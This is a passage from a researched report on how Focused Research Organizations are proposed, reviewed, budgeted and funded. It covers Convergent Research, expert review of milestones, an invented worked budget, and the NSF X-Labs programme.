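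Marblestone advises leaving the exact roles open at first, which fits what happened at EvE Bio. In November 2025, EvE Bio announced, in a post that Convergent Research (2025) shared, that Houskeeper would become chief executive and that Busa, the founding chief executive, would continue as chief scientific officer. The person best at defining a dataset may not be the best at getting other people to use it, and founders can hardly know this about each other when they write the proposal. Marblestone expects founders to learn a lot, both individually and as a group, and he told the Federation of American Scientists that Convergent had learned how much founding teams change.

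This advice conflicts somewhat with the need for one accountable leader. A reasonable compromise would be to keep roles loose during planning, name a chief executive before asking donors to commit, and stay open to changing even that choice. The change is far easier if the founding chief executive will accept a different job in the same organisation, as Busa did.

That is one reason to take Rodriques's warning about big egos seriously. In the same interview, he said people with big egos are very hard to manage and make it difficult to build a cohesive team. He said founders from academia should be especially careful, because such people are sometimes found in universities. University careers reward individual credit, and a scientist who has spent 20 years building a personal reputation may find it hard to work as one of 20 people on the same instrument. Rodriques speaks from experience as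 a co-founder of FutureHouse, a private research laboratory, but he gives no examples.

The British call came closest to this when it said that good founders thrive in collaborative environments. Few applicants would deny that they do, so asking former colleagues would probably tell Convergent more. A founder also needs enough self-confidence to leave a job and ask strangers for $30 million, so a strict filter against ego could remove some of the people best able to start an FRO. Convergent's own website makes a fairly immodest appeal to founders. It begins "Scientific explorers wanted for hazardous journey" and promises honour and recognition if they succeed. The wording echoes a famous and probably apocryphal advertisement for one of Ernest Shackleton's expeditions to Antarctica.

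Rodriques also warns against founders who see an FRO as a way to escape the tedious parts of science. They imagine that once they have the money, they can just work and stop worrying about publishing or talking to funders. He strongly disagrees, because papers and conversations with funders both bring feedback, and a team that gets feedback sooner can improve its work faster. He also thinks execution is almost always more important than concept. If he is right, Convergent should give more weight to what applicants have built than to how good their bottleneck sounds, although half of its published criteria are about the bottleneck and the plan.

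### Whether good scientists will join

Marblestone and Gamick once worried that good scientists would refuse to join an FRO, but now say that attracting talent is not an obstacle. Besides the department chairs, their recruits include people who helped to found major corporate research laboratories and people from government centres. Nobel laureates have approached them to ask whether an FRO would be the best way to advance a project. Marblestone says FROs appeal to many talented people because they want to work towards a big goal in a small, fast-moving team, which may matter more to them than the academic freedom they lose.

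The approaches from Nobel laureates are weak evidence, since asking about an FRO requires little commitment. The known founders are also inconclusive evidence, because most of them had no secure academic post to lose. Payne was finishing his studies, Busa worked for himself, and Lee and Ostrov worked at a laboratory whose business was likely to shrink as the pandemic eased. The department chairs would be much better evidence, but Marblestone and Gamick do not name them or say whether they resigned their chairs or took leave.

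An FRO's fifteenth employee takes a similar career risk to its founder, but has less say in the goal and gets less of the credit. So even if many people were willing to found FROs, there might not be enough willing to staff them.

Marblestone acknowledged the career risk in 2023. A scientist who spends five years at an FRO may have few papers to show a university afterwards, and people hesitate to join a new kind of institution if they might have to return to the old one. He thought the risk was lower because the team could start a company or join an existing one, and individuals could move to another FRO. He also thought that someone who planned to return to academia could write a first-author paper while the engineers organised their work differently, if the FRO planned for this from the start. He conceded that reducing the risk would be harder in a field with no prospect of a new industry,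 such as an obscure area of geology.

Convergent Research's *Get involved* gives applicants a more optimistic answer. It says that if an FRO goes well, its founders and employees will probably be the world's experts in whatever field or industry it has created. This is reasonable, but it is less reassuring for people whose FRO goes badly.

Forest Neurotech is an early example of the good outcome. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* lists Norman and Aflalo among the co-founders of Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company backed by OpenAI. Convergent still listed Norman as Forest's chief executive in May 2026, so it is unclear how he divides his time. The example shows that leading an FRO need not damage a career, at least in a field that already excites investors, and that a good leader may receive other offers before the FRO has finished.

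Pay remains the main difficulty when an FRO competes with technology companies for senior staff, and Marblestone and Gamick say that the mission has to help attract them. A startup could make up the difference with equity, but an FRO's leaders do not own the nonprofit they run. A midrange budget of about $350,000 per employee per year also has to cover equipment and buildings, so one specialist paid at a technology company's rate could use up the allowance for two or three people. FROs can sometimes recruit such people, as with Biederman, who came from Google and Verily, though he joined as a co-founder. The pay gap is probably widest for machine learning specialists, whom E11 Bio and CHI-FRO, the two projects Convergent classes under artificial intelligence, are likely to need.

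## Turning a short proposal into a plan

Anyone with an idea for an FRO can send Convergent Research a proposal of a few pages at any time. Staff give it a quick first read, call experts in the field, and go back to the proposer as often as necessary to work out whether the project could be an FRO. Convergent promises not to share a proposal outside the organisation without permission, and asks people to leave out confidential inventions they have not yet filed a patent for. The experts on these early calls may therefore hear only an outline of the idea.

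In its British call, Convergent Research added a step that took even less work. Applicants could submit a concept paper, a very brief form, and get feedback before writing a five-page proposal. The proposal had to give a clear reason why the project needed an FRO.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and Convergent have built a public library of short proposals that leave many details unspecified. In FAS's *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions*, for example, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording proposes to measure how the neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, respond to all of their inputs. He names the main techniques, promises open data and explains why neuroscientists would want the results, but gives no budget, headcount or schedule.

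He also argues that the work is too big for one laboratory, too complex for a loose collaboration and not profitable enough for a startup. FAS's *A Focused Research Organization to Quantify Ocean Carbon*, the short proposal for what became [C]Worthy, makes the same three claims in nearly the same words. The formula goes back at least to *A New Model for Science* (Cvitkovic, Marblestone and colleagues, 2022), a briefing paper that Convergent's staff helped to write. The claims may be true of both projects, but such standard wording does little to help the person screening the proposals judge them.

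Another proposal in the library, for a wearable device that tracks over 100 molecules in the body, makes a more specific case. According to the proposal, companies concentrate on the few molecules most relevant to diabetes because the sensors already work and insurers pay predictably. Convergent's staff could check that by calling someone at such a company.

### Why near-misses fail

Excellent scientists with good ideas can make any of the most common mistakes listed earlier: proposing a bigger budget for an existing lab, a building of independent researchers, a startup funded by grants, or an attempt to solve the field's most famous problem. These proposals fail for different reasons.

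Before any FRO existed, Marblestone explained the trouble with academic labs in a podcast interview, Idea Machines' *Focusing on Research with Adam Marblestone*. To map a mouse's brain, somebody has to make tissue slicing more reliable and get the slices onto a microscope automatically. This work is essential but doesn't give a graduate student a novel paper. The whole system might need five or six such jobs at once, and none is very exciting until the others are finished. If everybody spends 60% of their time on a thesis and 40% on the shared system, they can all see that the system probably won't get finished, so each has another reason to concentrate on the thesis.

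Suppose a system has five parts, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready. The chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A larger grant would pay for more students, but each student would still need their own papers.

A proposal to expand a lab's current work usually doesn't justify starting a new nonprofit. The lab is already managing to do the work, so a nonprofit would add months of fundraising and administration for no obvious gain. A proposer can address this by naming the engineers the lab could not hire and the necessary tasks whose results nobody could publish.

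Twenty researchers with separate projects don't need an FRO, because if one of them left, the others could carry on as before. In an FRO, losing the only person who understands the microscope might stop everyone. Rodriques told the Federation of American Scientists that there is also a need for more open-ended institutes, so a proposal for separate projects may deserve money from another funder.

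A startup idea should go to investors if sales could pay for it, but that can be hard to judge. Cvitkovic and colleagues give three examples of tools that could never have recovered their costs through sales to academic labs and young companies: the Neuropixels probe for recording from neurons, the UK Biobank's health data, and TensorFlow, a free software library for machine learning. TensorFlow is an awkward example because Google developed it and could benefit without selling it. A founder therefore has to ask both whether laboratories could afford the tool and whether any company would gain enough from it to build and share it.

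Marblestone advises founders to say what they will build, rather than propose to investigate a question, solve a general area or form a strong collaboration. The most tempting mistake is to attack a field's biggest question directly, because donors and journalists already know why it matters, but it is hard to turn a question into a job for 20 people.

Kording's worm project is a borderline case. Nobody can say when the team will finish if the goal is to understand how neurons compute. But the team can specify and budget for a complete set of measurements for one species, along with methods that others can reuse. The same scientist might propose either goal, and the talks with Convergent's staff are a chance to move from the first to the second.

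### Leaving work to other institutions

Convergent's rule is to leave work to existing institutions where possible, since an FRO takes a lot of effort to fund, launch and run. Applying the rule means guessing what other institutions would do, and they sometimes do more than expected. In Enduring Planet's interview *Breaking scientific barriers with a Focused Research Organization*, Gamick compares FROs to the "strike team" inside Google DeepMind that developed AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein shapes. A reviewer who assumed that no company would do such work would have been wrong. The safest approach is probably to ask the most likely lab or company directly what it would have to change to take on the work.

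The rule allows an FRO to have ties to an older institution, as long as the host would let the team work in the way the project needs. The British call, for example, accepted proposals affiliated with existing organisations if the FRO could have a dedicated full-time team and make its own decisions.

### The screen for harm

Convergent also asks whether a project could do too much damage if it succeeded. It regularly consults experts on specific risks and says it has ruled out three or four potential FROs on such grounds, for example because the possible harms were too large compared with the benefits.

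This matters more for an FRO than for most research projects, because an FRO tries to make a capability cheap and widely available. For example, a method for engineering unfamiliar microbes might help people develop medicines but also help someone make a dangerous organism, and nobody can withdraw the method once the team has released it openly.

Three or four rejected projects is a fairly large number compared with the ten or so FROs that Convergent has launched, but small compared with the ideas it has considered. The British call alone drew nearly 100 applications. Convergent does not name the rejected projects or explain who decides and by what standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the screen is strict.

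A risky subject need not rule out a project. Cvitkovic and colleagues argue that an FRO is a better choice than a startup for work on storing carbon in the ocean, because the method carries unknown dangers and needs thorough safety testing before wide use. An early conversation about harm could therefore change what the team builds or how it releases the results, without ending the project. It would make sense to repeat the conversation once the full plan exists, since a short proposal may not contain enough technical detail to reveal the danger.

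### What the full proposal contains

After the first screen, Convergent checks whether a donor might be interested, and then helps the founding team write a much longer document. Convergent Research's *About FROs* lists scoping, technical roadmapping, operational planning, budgeting and fundraising among the things it helps with at this stage. From the various descriptions that Convergent and its founders have given, the plan has to answer at least these questions:

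- **Output.** What exactly will the team build?
- **Improvement.** By how much will it beat existing tools, and on what measure?
- **Users.** Who will use it, and what will they do with it that they can't do now?
- **Milestones.** How will the team and its donors know whether the project is working?
- **Team and budget.** Who has to be hired, when, and at what cost?
- **Ending.** Where will the output go when the FRO closes?

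The improvement has to be large. Marblestone asks for something "massively and disruptively better" than the state of the art, and compares the ambition to next-generation DNA sequencing or to ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped start the boom in deep learning. A multiple means little unless the team defines what it is measuring. Published figures for the Parallel Squared Technology Institute include an aim of scaling protein analysis by 100 times, a 27-fold improvement in cost-performance, and a nearly 30-fold increase in the number of samples that researchers can run in parallel. These may all be accurate, but they measure different things, and a donor needs to know which of them the team is promising.

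Convergent says much of the review goes into how researchers would use the output. In the British programme, founders had to interview users and organise a roadmapping workshop while they developed their plans. This is a good use of time before launch, when the design is still easy to change. If a team learned, for instance, that its intended users would rather send samples to a central facility than buy a machine, it would need a different budget and a different kind of staff.

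Marblestone and Gamick ask founders to think about what follows an FRO in terms of web addresses. A ".org" would be a lasting foundation, a ".gov" a public service with state support, and a ".com" a business. An FRO can also choose something in between, but Convergent says academics and nonprofits will keep free use of the FRO's intellectual property for research in any case. Gamick considers a project a failure if nobody takes up the technology afterwards, even if the team built it. She also advises nonprofits to work out their intellectual property policy early, because that makes it much easier to start a company or donate assets later.

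The budget comes last in her account of planning. The founders first choose milestones that are challenging but technically feasible, then work out the team, money and five-year schedule they would need to reach them. If they took the easier route of starting from the amount a donor might give, they could end up with a project that merely fits the money. The British call, however, included a suggested budget of £10 million to £14 million over three to five years, and applicants who needed more were asked to explain how they would raise the rest.

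### How experts review it

Experts in the relevant fields review the full proposal and help improve it. Marblestone says that all of Convergent's FROs have been through extensive peer review, although he and Rodriques suggested in 2020 that a single programme manager could select FROs instead of a committee of reviewers. They feared that a committee would avoid projects whose feasibility or value was disputed.

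Marblestone still thinks that nobody should design an FRO by committee, and that review can't remove the risk. He cares most about how people use the reviewers' comments. A reviewer who says that a sensor will be too noisy has given the team a problem to solve or a test to run early. An average score from five reviewers would hide that information, and might stop the project because one of them disliked the whole idea. Convergent has not published any reviews, so outsiders can't see how often an objection changed a plan or stopped one.

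In autumn 2023, FAS and the forecasting platform Metaculus provided a useful outside check by asking 20 experts to review five two-page FRO proposals in the life sciences. Convergent had sourced the proposals, according to FAS's advance announcement. Each expert reviewed one proposal and estimated the chance of reaching each of two milestones and how much reaching it would matter to science and society.

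According to FAS's *Predicting Progress*, the experts mostly liked this approach, partly because it separated whether something could happen from whether it would matter. Their main complaint was that the proposals lacked detail on methods and earlier results, and a few also wanted to know who would do what. These gaps show why two pages are not enough to judge whether a project is feasible. FAS points out that the proposers had not written these documents to apply for funding, so the gaps are not evidence that Convergent's full proposals are weak.

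Some reviewers also found loopholes in the milestones. One milestone was to screen tens of thousands of genes from viruses that infect bacteria and publish promising interactions. A reviewer noted that a team could do this badly and still claim success, and suggested splitting it into smaller steps, such as building the library of genes, confirming that the genes work in the test cells, screening them against 20 types of virus, and distributing the library to other scientists. FAS concluded that proposers should not write their milestones alone, because they would have an incentive to keep them vague.

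### From fixed milestones to adaptable ones

Convergent's view of milestones has changed considerably. Cvitkovic and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an FRO would set quantifiable milestones at the start to determine whether it had succeeded, and that its continued funding might depend on them. They thought fixed goals would keep the team focused and make the project easier for donors to understand.

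This resembles how DARPA handles some of its contracts. DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreements* requires each milestone to have a description, completion criteria, a due date and a payment schedule. Such a schedule protects the agency from paying for work it never receives. But if the team learns in the second year that a different chemical would work better, it can either keep working towards the old target to get paid or stop to renegotiate.

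Marblestone and Gamick found that milestones were hard to forecast and that teams learned most from their own failures. The teams also could not simply copy startups, because a startup can track its revenue, users or next round of investment, while a team building a scientific instrument may have none of these for years.

They now recommend several levels of target. The highest is one clear and lasting aim, which they call a North Star. Go/no-go points test whether the project's basic premise is sound, and may justify abandoning it early. Intermediate milestones are specific but can change, and they either build confidence or prompt the team to try another approach. The lowest level consists of practical quarterly objectives, such as hiring a lab manager or rerunning a set of samples.

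A struggling team could keep moving its targets and never admit failure. Grant agreements limit this because they specify what the FRO will deliver for the money, and Gamick warns that changing scope is harder for an FRO than for an ordinary company. *About FROs* still describes the milestones as specified in advance and quantifiable. The flexibility therefore has to be in how the team reaches its targets, and donors need to know from the start which targets the team may change by itself.

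One proposal in the FAS exercise shows how to set a specific target while leaving the method flexible. The team would reduce antibiotic resistance by 90% in one strain of bacteria in a 300-gallon fish tank. A reviewer noticed that the wording let the team change the strain, or how it delivered its gene-editing tool, if the first choice proved too difficult. The 90% reduction would still be easy to check.

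### A worked budget

This example and its numbers are invented. Ecologists want to know how insect populations are changing, but specialists have to identify the contents of each trap by hand. A founding team proposes a machine that sorts, photographs and reads a little DNA from every insect. The team wants a budget of $30 million for 20 people over five years. That is $300,000 per person per year, which has to cover equipment, buildings and administration as well as salaries.

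The team's targets might look like this:

| Kind of target | Invented example | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed aim | Any field station can identify the insects in its traps for a tenth of today's cost | Not during the project |
| First go/no-go point, end of year 1 | A prototype tells 200 similar species apart with 95% accuracy | Only if the donors agree |
| Second go/no-go point, end of year 2 | Two outside labs run the machine without help and get matching counts | Only if the donors agree |
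| Intermediate milestone | The machine handles 5,000 insects a day | When the team learns something important |
| Quarterly objective | Stop small flies from sticking to the tray | Several times a year |

The team does not need 20 people on the first day. It could start with 8 and grow as it learns what works:

| Year | Staff | Spending | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
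| 2 | 18 | $5.4 million | $7.8 million |
| 3 | 24 | $7.2 million | $15.0 million |
| 4 | 26 | $7.8 million | $22.8 million |
| 5 | 24 | $7.2 million | $30.0 million |

If the prototype fails the first test and the team stops, $27.6 million remains unspent. With 20 people from the start, the team would have spent $6 million by then, leaving $24 million. Stopping at the second test would leave $22.2 million.

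The tests also change what a donor should expect to pay for a success. Suppose the project has a 40% chance of failing the first test and, if it passes, a 25% chance of failing the second. Its chance of passing both is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. The expected spending is then:

(0.4 × $2.4 million) + (0.15 × $7.8 million) + (0.45 × $30 million) = about $15.6 million

A donor who funded many projects like this one would spend about $35 million for each project that passed both tests. If every project ran for five years regardless of its test results, the figure would be about $67 million.

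These savings are somewhat overstated. A real team would probably buy expensive equipment early, and closing an organisation also costs money. Gamick warns that if an FRO delays hiring people such as a lab manager, the chief executive ends up doing their work. The first test is also useful only if it addresses the project's most doubtful assumption. If the team spent the first year on an attractive casing for the machine and left species identification until the third, it would save far less on the same budget.

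Somebody also has to be willing to stop the project. Marblestone and Gamick would like ways to give a project just enough money to face its first challenges and find out whether a full FRO is practical. They do not describe an FRO that closed at a go/no-go point, so it is unclear how well these tests work when 20 people's jobs depend on the result.

### What the plan shows about its author

Convergent says its British interviews assessed leadership potential as well as technical merit. It does not say that it uses the process of writing the full proposal to judge the founder, but its staff almost certainly learn something about the founder during months of joint work. What follows is inference.

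The go/no-go points probably reveal the most about a founder. A founder who can name a result that would end the project has thought about how it might fail, and may be more willing to tell the donors if it does. If a founder can't name one, they may not understand the main risk or may be too attached to the idea. The budget can show how well a founder finds advice outside their field. A biologist who has never managed software engineers has to ask somebody what they cost and how long their work takes, and the quality of the answer depends a good deal on who that is.

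Reviews and user interviews show how founders react to bad news. Some will argue with every comment, and others will accept them all and end up with a plan that has no clear aim. A good founder should be able to drop a favourite feature that users don't want, but also explain why a sceptical reviewer is wrong. If there are several founders, staff can also see whether they share the work or one person writes everything.

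How the plan changed during drafting is better evidence of a founder's ability than the finished document, because Convergent's staff and outside experts have helped to write it. The document also doesn't show whether the founder can do much of a chief executive's job. Marblestone and Gamick say that some founders struggle to make important decisions quickly, to release results before they seem perfect, and to manage a fast-growing team. A careful scientist could write an excellent plan over six months and still be bad at all three.

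Convergent tells donors that a gift of $1 million or more could let a prospective team do full-time research to reduce a project's risks while writing the proposal. This would test the founders more fully than writing alone, because they would have to spend money, meet deadlines and perhaps work with people they had hired. Paying them would also make the process fairer, since it otherwise favours people with savings or a tolerant employer.

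## Raising money for candidate leaders

Convergent starts looking for money long before a project has a full plan. After screening a short proposal, staff consider whether anyone in their network of funders might want to fund the project. Convergent says it helps the founding team develop the project only if there is "sufficient funder interest", but it does not define "sufficient". The long technical proposal, expert reviews and months of joint planning come later, and even then the donor has usually not promised anything.

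A strong candidate can therefore pass the scientific screening and still fail to get funding. Suppose an archaeologist proposes a cheap, automatic way to date pottery, and experts agree that it would transform the field. If none of Convergent's donors cares about archaeology, the project stops there.

Convergent does not explain why it checks for a donor so early. The most likely reason is that a full proposal takes founders, staff and reviewers months of work, and Convergent has no fund of its own to pay for the project afterwards. Founders would also be giving up other opportunities for an organisation that might never exist. But an early check probably leads some donors to turn down projects that a full plan would have persuaded them to support. The experts in the FAS forecasting exercise complained that two-page proposals lacked detail, and a donor at this stage may not have much more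 information.

How much this matters depends on what the donors want to fund. Convergent Research thanks 47 funders on its website, one of them anonymous. At least seven work mainly on climate, oceans or the environment, including the Carbon to Sea Initiative and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. A candidate with an ocean carbon project could approach several of these. The list also includes broad science funders, such as the Wellcome Trust and the Sloan Foundation, and a few that support AI safety. The archaeologist would probably have to persuade one of the broad funders.

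Candidates who fail this check can still look for a donor themselves. Convergent says nobody needs its permission to start an FRO, and it encourages others to try their own versions. Candidates could also adapt the project to suit an available donor, but this is risky if it changes what the team will build. For example, a dating machine redesigned for forensic laboratories might attract more money but be of little use to archaeologists.

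### What donors can pay for

Convergent describes three levels of gift:

| Size of gift | What it can pay for | What it offers a candidate leader |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | Anchoring a new FRO, or a promise to anchor one in a chosen area if Convergent develops a suitable project | The commitment that makes a launch possible |
| $1 million or more | A share of an FRO that already has an anchor funder, or full-time research by a founding team that is still writing its proposal | The rest of the budget, or a paid chance to test the idea |
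| $10,000 or more | Surveys of scientific fields and the search for new projects | A chance to describe a gap and meet people who might help close it |

Top-level donors can choose from a catalogue of ideas that Convergent has reviewed. They can also name a field and promise to fund an FRO there before anyone has proposed one. Convergent then has to find both a project and a leader, so a recruiter may approach a capable person in that field who has never looked for funding.

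An anchor gift doesn't have to cover the whole budget. For a mid-sized FRO costing $35 million, a $10 million gift would cover less than a third. The team would need 25 gifts of $1 million to cover the rest, so in practice it probably needs another large donor. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, lists two $1 million gifts to Convergent, from the Merkin Family Foundation and the Probabilistic Computing Foundation, but not which project each one supported.

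Donors who join an existing FRO can make their gifts conditional on adequate progress. This makes it easier for them to commit, but it moves some of the risk to the leader. For example, a five-year FRO might have a budget of $30 million, of which $10 million depends on a result in the third year. If the team spends $6 million a year, the guaranteed $20 million lasts three years and four months. The leader would have to decide whether to hire for the fourth year without knowing if the other $10 million will come.

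At the lowest level, about $60,000 pays for a workshop and a white paper. This is tiny compared with the cost of an FRO and may be the most realistic way into a neglected field. Our archaeologist might find someone to fund a workshop on dating methods, then use the white paper to interest a larger donor.

### Where the money goes and who employs the leader

Convergent says it does not fund FROs directly, which seems to mean that it has no money of its own to award to projects it selects. Donors' money does pass through its accounts. The three levels are for gifts to Convergent Research itself, and the organisation calls the FROs its subsidiaries.

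Summaries of its tax filings suggest how close the arrangement is. According to Intellispect's *Convergent Research Inc*, Convergent had 146 employees at the end of 2023. That is far more than it would need to survey fields and talk to donors, so many of them probably worked for FROs. Grantable's *Convergent Research Inc* gives names and pay from a 2024 filing, and two of the people on it ran FROs:

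- **Cultivarium.** Henry Lee, the chief executive, received $342,180.
- **EvE Bio.** William Busa, who was chief executive at the time, received $339,475.

The filing also lists pay for two of Forest Neurotech's founders, $472,269 for William Biederman and $330,062 for Tyson Aflalo. Biederman, an engineer, earned more than Marblestone, who received $431,025 for running the parent organisation. FROs compete with technology companies for people like Biederman. A chief executive's pay alone uses up nearly all of the $350,000 a year that a typical budget allows per employee, so other salaries have to be lower on average.

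Working inside an existing charity lets a new leader's team accept tax-deductible gifts and pay salaries without first setting up a separate nonprofit. In return, Convergent has considerable power over the project. Marblestone and Gamick say it can hold teams to their most important milestones and guide major changes in strategy or in the executive team. It also acts as an intermediary with funders and helps teams make the case for a change of direction. A donor may find this reassuring when the leader has never run anything, but a candidate who expects a startup founder's control should ask before signing who can overrule or replace them.

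Convergent's accounts can make it look richer than it is. Intellispect reports that Convergent had revenue of $100.2 million and expenses of $30.2 million in 2023. American nonprofits often record a multi-year gift as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so much of the $70 million difference was probably money for work that FROs had yet to do.

A donor's money is hard to trace to a particular American FRO, and Convergent's own list of funders does not show which FROs each one funded. Granted AI's *Convergent Research Inc* reports $50.1 million in grants from a single foundation, about an eighth of everything Convergent says it has raised. Those grants could have paid for one very large FRO or provided the core funding for several. The clearest link between a named funder and named projects is in Britain, where ARIA funded Meridial and Echo Labs.

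Candidates can't easily look up who paid for similar FROs, how much each donor gave, or how long the fundraising took. Someone planning an instrument for immunology, for example, probably has to rely on Convergent's staff for this information.

### Why it is hard to raise more money halfway through

All researchers have to raise money, but Marblestone and Gamick say this is even harder for a fast-moving FRO that needs more money partway through its project. They do not explain why, but there are some likely reasons. An FRO in its third year may have only a half-built microscope to show. A new donor may prefer starting something to rescuing somebody else's project. The chief executive has to do most of the fundraising just when the team needs them to make technical decisions, and good employees may start looking for other jobs once they know when the money runs out.

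Convergent therefore tries to secure as much of the budget as it can before launch, ideally from several donors with similar aims. Having several protects the FRO if one loses interest, but Marblestone and Gamick note that donors may have different priorities. For an ocean carbon project, one donor might want quick estimates that companies can use, while another might want the team to spend longer studying harm to marine life. The leader has to agree on milestones that satisfy both.

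Convergent also presses teams to work out how little they need. Partners can reduce that amount. Forest Neurotech saved months of work by using an existing ultrasound chip from Butterfly Network. [C]Worthy worked with CarbonPlan, an established climate data nonprofit, to package and distribute its models. A candidate who finds a partner like this before approaching donors can ask for less money and has removed one way the project could fail.

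Funding an FRO in full at the start is a large bet on a leader who has often never run an organisation of this size. Marblestone and Gamick want smaller starts, which would reduce that bet. A $1 million gift for full-time research before launch is one way to start smaller, and ARIA's founder residency was another. As of autumn 2025, they said they were still looking for such funding.

Starting small can easily recreate the problem it was meant to solve, because a team that spends $1 million to show that its idea works and then needs $29 million more has to raise almost the whole budget while its employees wait. A donor would do better to promise the full amount at the start and release it in stages. In the invented insect project, the donor could commit $30 million and pay out only $2.4 million before the first test. The team could continue without a gap if it succeeded, and the donor would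 lose little if it failed. The donor would still have to keep the rest of the money available, which may be why few seem to offer this.

Convergent's longer-term solution is to build relationships with donors who might support many of its projects. If it succeeds, a candidate would depend less on finding the one donor who loves their field. Convergent's opinion of the candidate would also matter more, since these donors would presumably rely on its advice.

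### The case for open calls

Rodriques thinks governments could improve on this arrangement. In his interview with the Federation of American Scientists, he called the current process "somewhat ad hoc", because somebody has to match goals, projects, teams and philanthropists each time. A federal agency could instead announce an open competition with a clear timetable and money for the winners. He accepts that philanthropic money can be fast, but expects federal money to be more systematic and predictable. He thinks this would produce the best FROs.

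The argument is fairly convincing from a candidate's point of view. Scientists can learn from an open call what the judges want and when they will decide, so those who know no philanthropists can plan around it. It also gives them a reason, which they often lack now, to spend evenings on a proposal.

Rodriques adds that governments can bring in partners from the start and connect an FRO to a larger effort. For example, an FRO might make a kind of measurement much cheaper, and a federal programme could then use the method to collect data nationwide. An agency could also fund several FROs to remove different bottlenecks in one field. Few private donors could afford to do the same.

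In August 2025, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a more detailed plan for what he called X-Labs. According to AIP, the American Institute of Physics, he proposed 25 federally funded labs for AI in science, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. The total would be between $1.75 billion and $8.75 billion. The plan includes these kinds of organisation:

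- **X01** labs would explore a broad problem area, with more room for unexpected discoveries.
- **X02** labs would build a defined tool, system or dataset, much as FROs do.
- **X03** organisations would find, launch and oversee other labs, as Convergent does.

The X03 grants would probably make the most difference to candidate leaders. An organisation with a block grant could begin developing a promising project before any donor had shown interest in it. The archaeologist would then have to convince only the organisation's staff and reviewers, at least until the project became expensive.

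The federal government has taken up part of the idea. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with FROs, and on 12 December 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for comments on a plan to fund independent research organisations, then called Tech Labs. NSF initially proposed up to $1 billion. In May 2026, it announced $1.5 billion over ten years for the programme, now called X-Labs.

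### How NSF's programme works

A team that wins an X-Labs award starts with a planning period called Phase 0. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reports that this period lasts nine months and pays each team up to $1.5 million. NSF then chooses which teams continue to Phase 1, which provides $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years. Teams that do well in Phase 1 can move on to a second funding period on similar terms.

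Phase 0 is close to what Marblestone and Gamick want, because it pays a team to test and plan its project before anyone commits tens of millions of dollars. Leaders normally don't have to work full time on the project until Phase 1 starts, so a professor could plan an X-Lab without resigning. Each team also has to submit small, medium and large budgets for Phase 1 and explain what the extra money would achieve. Private donors might usefully ask for the same information.

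The number of labs NSF could fund depends heavily on the size and length of the awards. If every lab received the maximum for three years in each full phase, each would cost $301.5 million and NSF could afford only four. If every lab received the minimum for two years in each phase, NSF could afford about 36. These estimates leave out the cost of running the programme and of teams that drop out after planning.

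AIP reports that NSF staff said the programme was not limited to very established scientists, which gives candidates without an established record some hope. Under the NSF solicitation, applicants submit an eight-page written proposal, and the best then give an oral presentation. NSF gives roughly equal weight to the team and the mission. But at the written stage it also considers whether the senior people have "demonstrated a record of success", which favours those who have led something before. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot hold senior roles, even if they are also citizens of another country.

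NSF pays a team only after it completes each milestone. A new nonprofit with no savings might struggle to cover salaries in the meantime, so it helps to have a host organisation that can lend it money. Some Phase 1 payments are for regular reports and work more like ordinary funding, but most of the money depends on measurable technical progress. Teams may renegotiate milestones and do not have to achieve all of them to be considered for the next phase. These terms are more flexible than the rigid targets Convergent gave up, but a team whose experiment fails could still run short of cash.

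#### Whether Convergent's model would qualify

The first version of NSF's rules required that an X-Lab be able to spend money, change its technical approach and hire people without a parent institution's approval, and barred it from sharing a leadership board with a parent. Those conditions would be hard to meet under Convergent's arrangement, in which an FRO's executives are on Convergent's payroll and its board includes Convergent's staff.

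NSF later softened its autonomy requirements. R&D World reports that an amendment turned the "autonomy factor test" into an "assessment", and that an NSF adviser said it was not a set of bright-line rules. The solicitation also allows another organisation to host a team during Phase 0 while the team sets up independent governance. Convergent could perhaps host a team and then step back before Phase 1. It would have to give up much of the control it now has over its FROs, and the leader would lose Convergent's supervision and some of its protection.

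NSF's solicitation is for teams with a specific technical mission, so it does not seem to offer the block grants that Watney proposed for organisations like Convergent. Rodriques had hoped that federal agencies would support such organisations as well as individual FROs.

#### Whose ideas the programme leaves out

An open call also has limits, because NSF chooses the topics. The first were scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and quantum systems. In September 2026, NSF added AI for physical systems, the link between a protein's sequence and its function, and more energy-efficient computing. Our archaeologist might just fit under scientific instruments, but a mathematician who wanted to build something like Lean would have to wait for a suitable topic. NSF asked the public to suggest more topics.

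The programme's aims also differ from Convergent's. NSF wants teams to move beyond publications and datasets and produce commercially viable platforms that private investors will help expand. Rodriques had urged NSF to support work that was far from commercial use or intended as open source. EvE Bio, whose main output is a dataset, might have struggled to qualify. The solicitation does require a plan to make the technology widely accessible, so some public goods could still fit.

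University researchers may face another selection before NSF sees their proposals. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, an organisation can lead only two proposals per topic, so the university runs its own competition first. Its deadline for the protein topic was three months before NSF's. The limit would presumably also apply to Convergent if it wanted to host several teams working on the same topic.

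#### What NSF had awarded by December 2026

NSF has been less predictable so far than Rodriques hoped. AIP reported that the agency expected to select teams in the first half of 2026, but proposals for the first two topics were not due until July, and R&D World reported that NSF planned to start Phase 0 in December. When that article appeared, shortly before the July deadline for quantum proposals, NSF had not written the criteria for advancing teams to Phase 1. In the solicitation, it promised only that teams would have them by the start of Phase 0.

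In early December 2026, NSF's programme page still listed no winning teams. If Phase 0 begins that month and lasts nine months, the first large payments would come in about September 2027 at the earliest. A leader who applied in July 2026 would then have waited about 14 months for money to build anything, with at most $1.5 million for planning in the meantime.

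## The UK founder residency, from open call to launch

The UK founder residency was a small version of the open competition that Rodriques wants from the US government. In 2025, Convergent invited founders to apply on a fixed timetable, and ARIA planned from the start to fund one or two of the resulting FROs. This is the only run of Convergent's process with public numbers.

### What ARIA wanted

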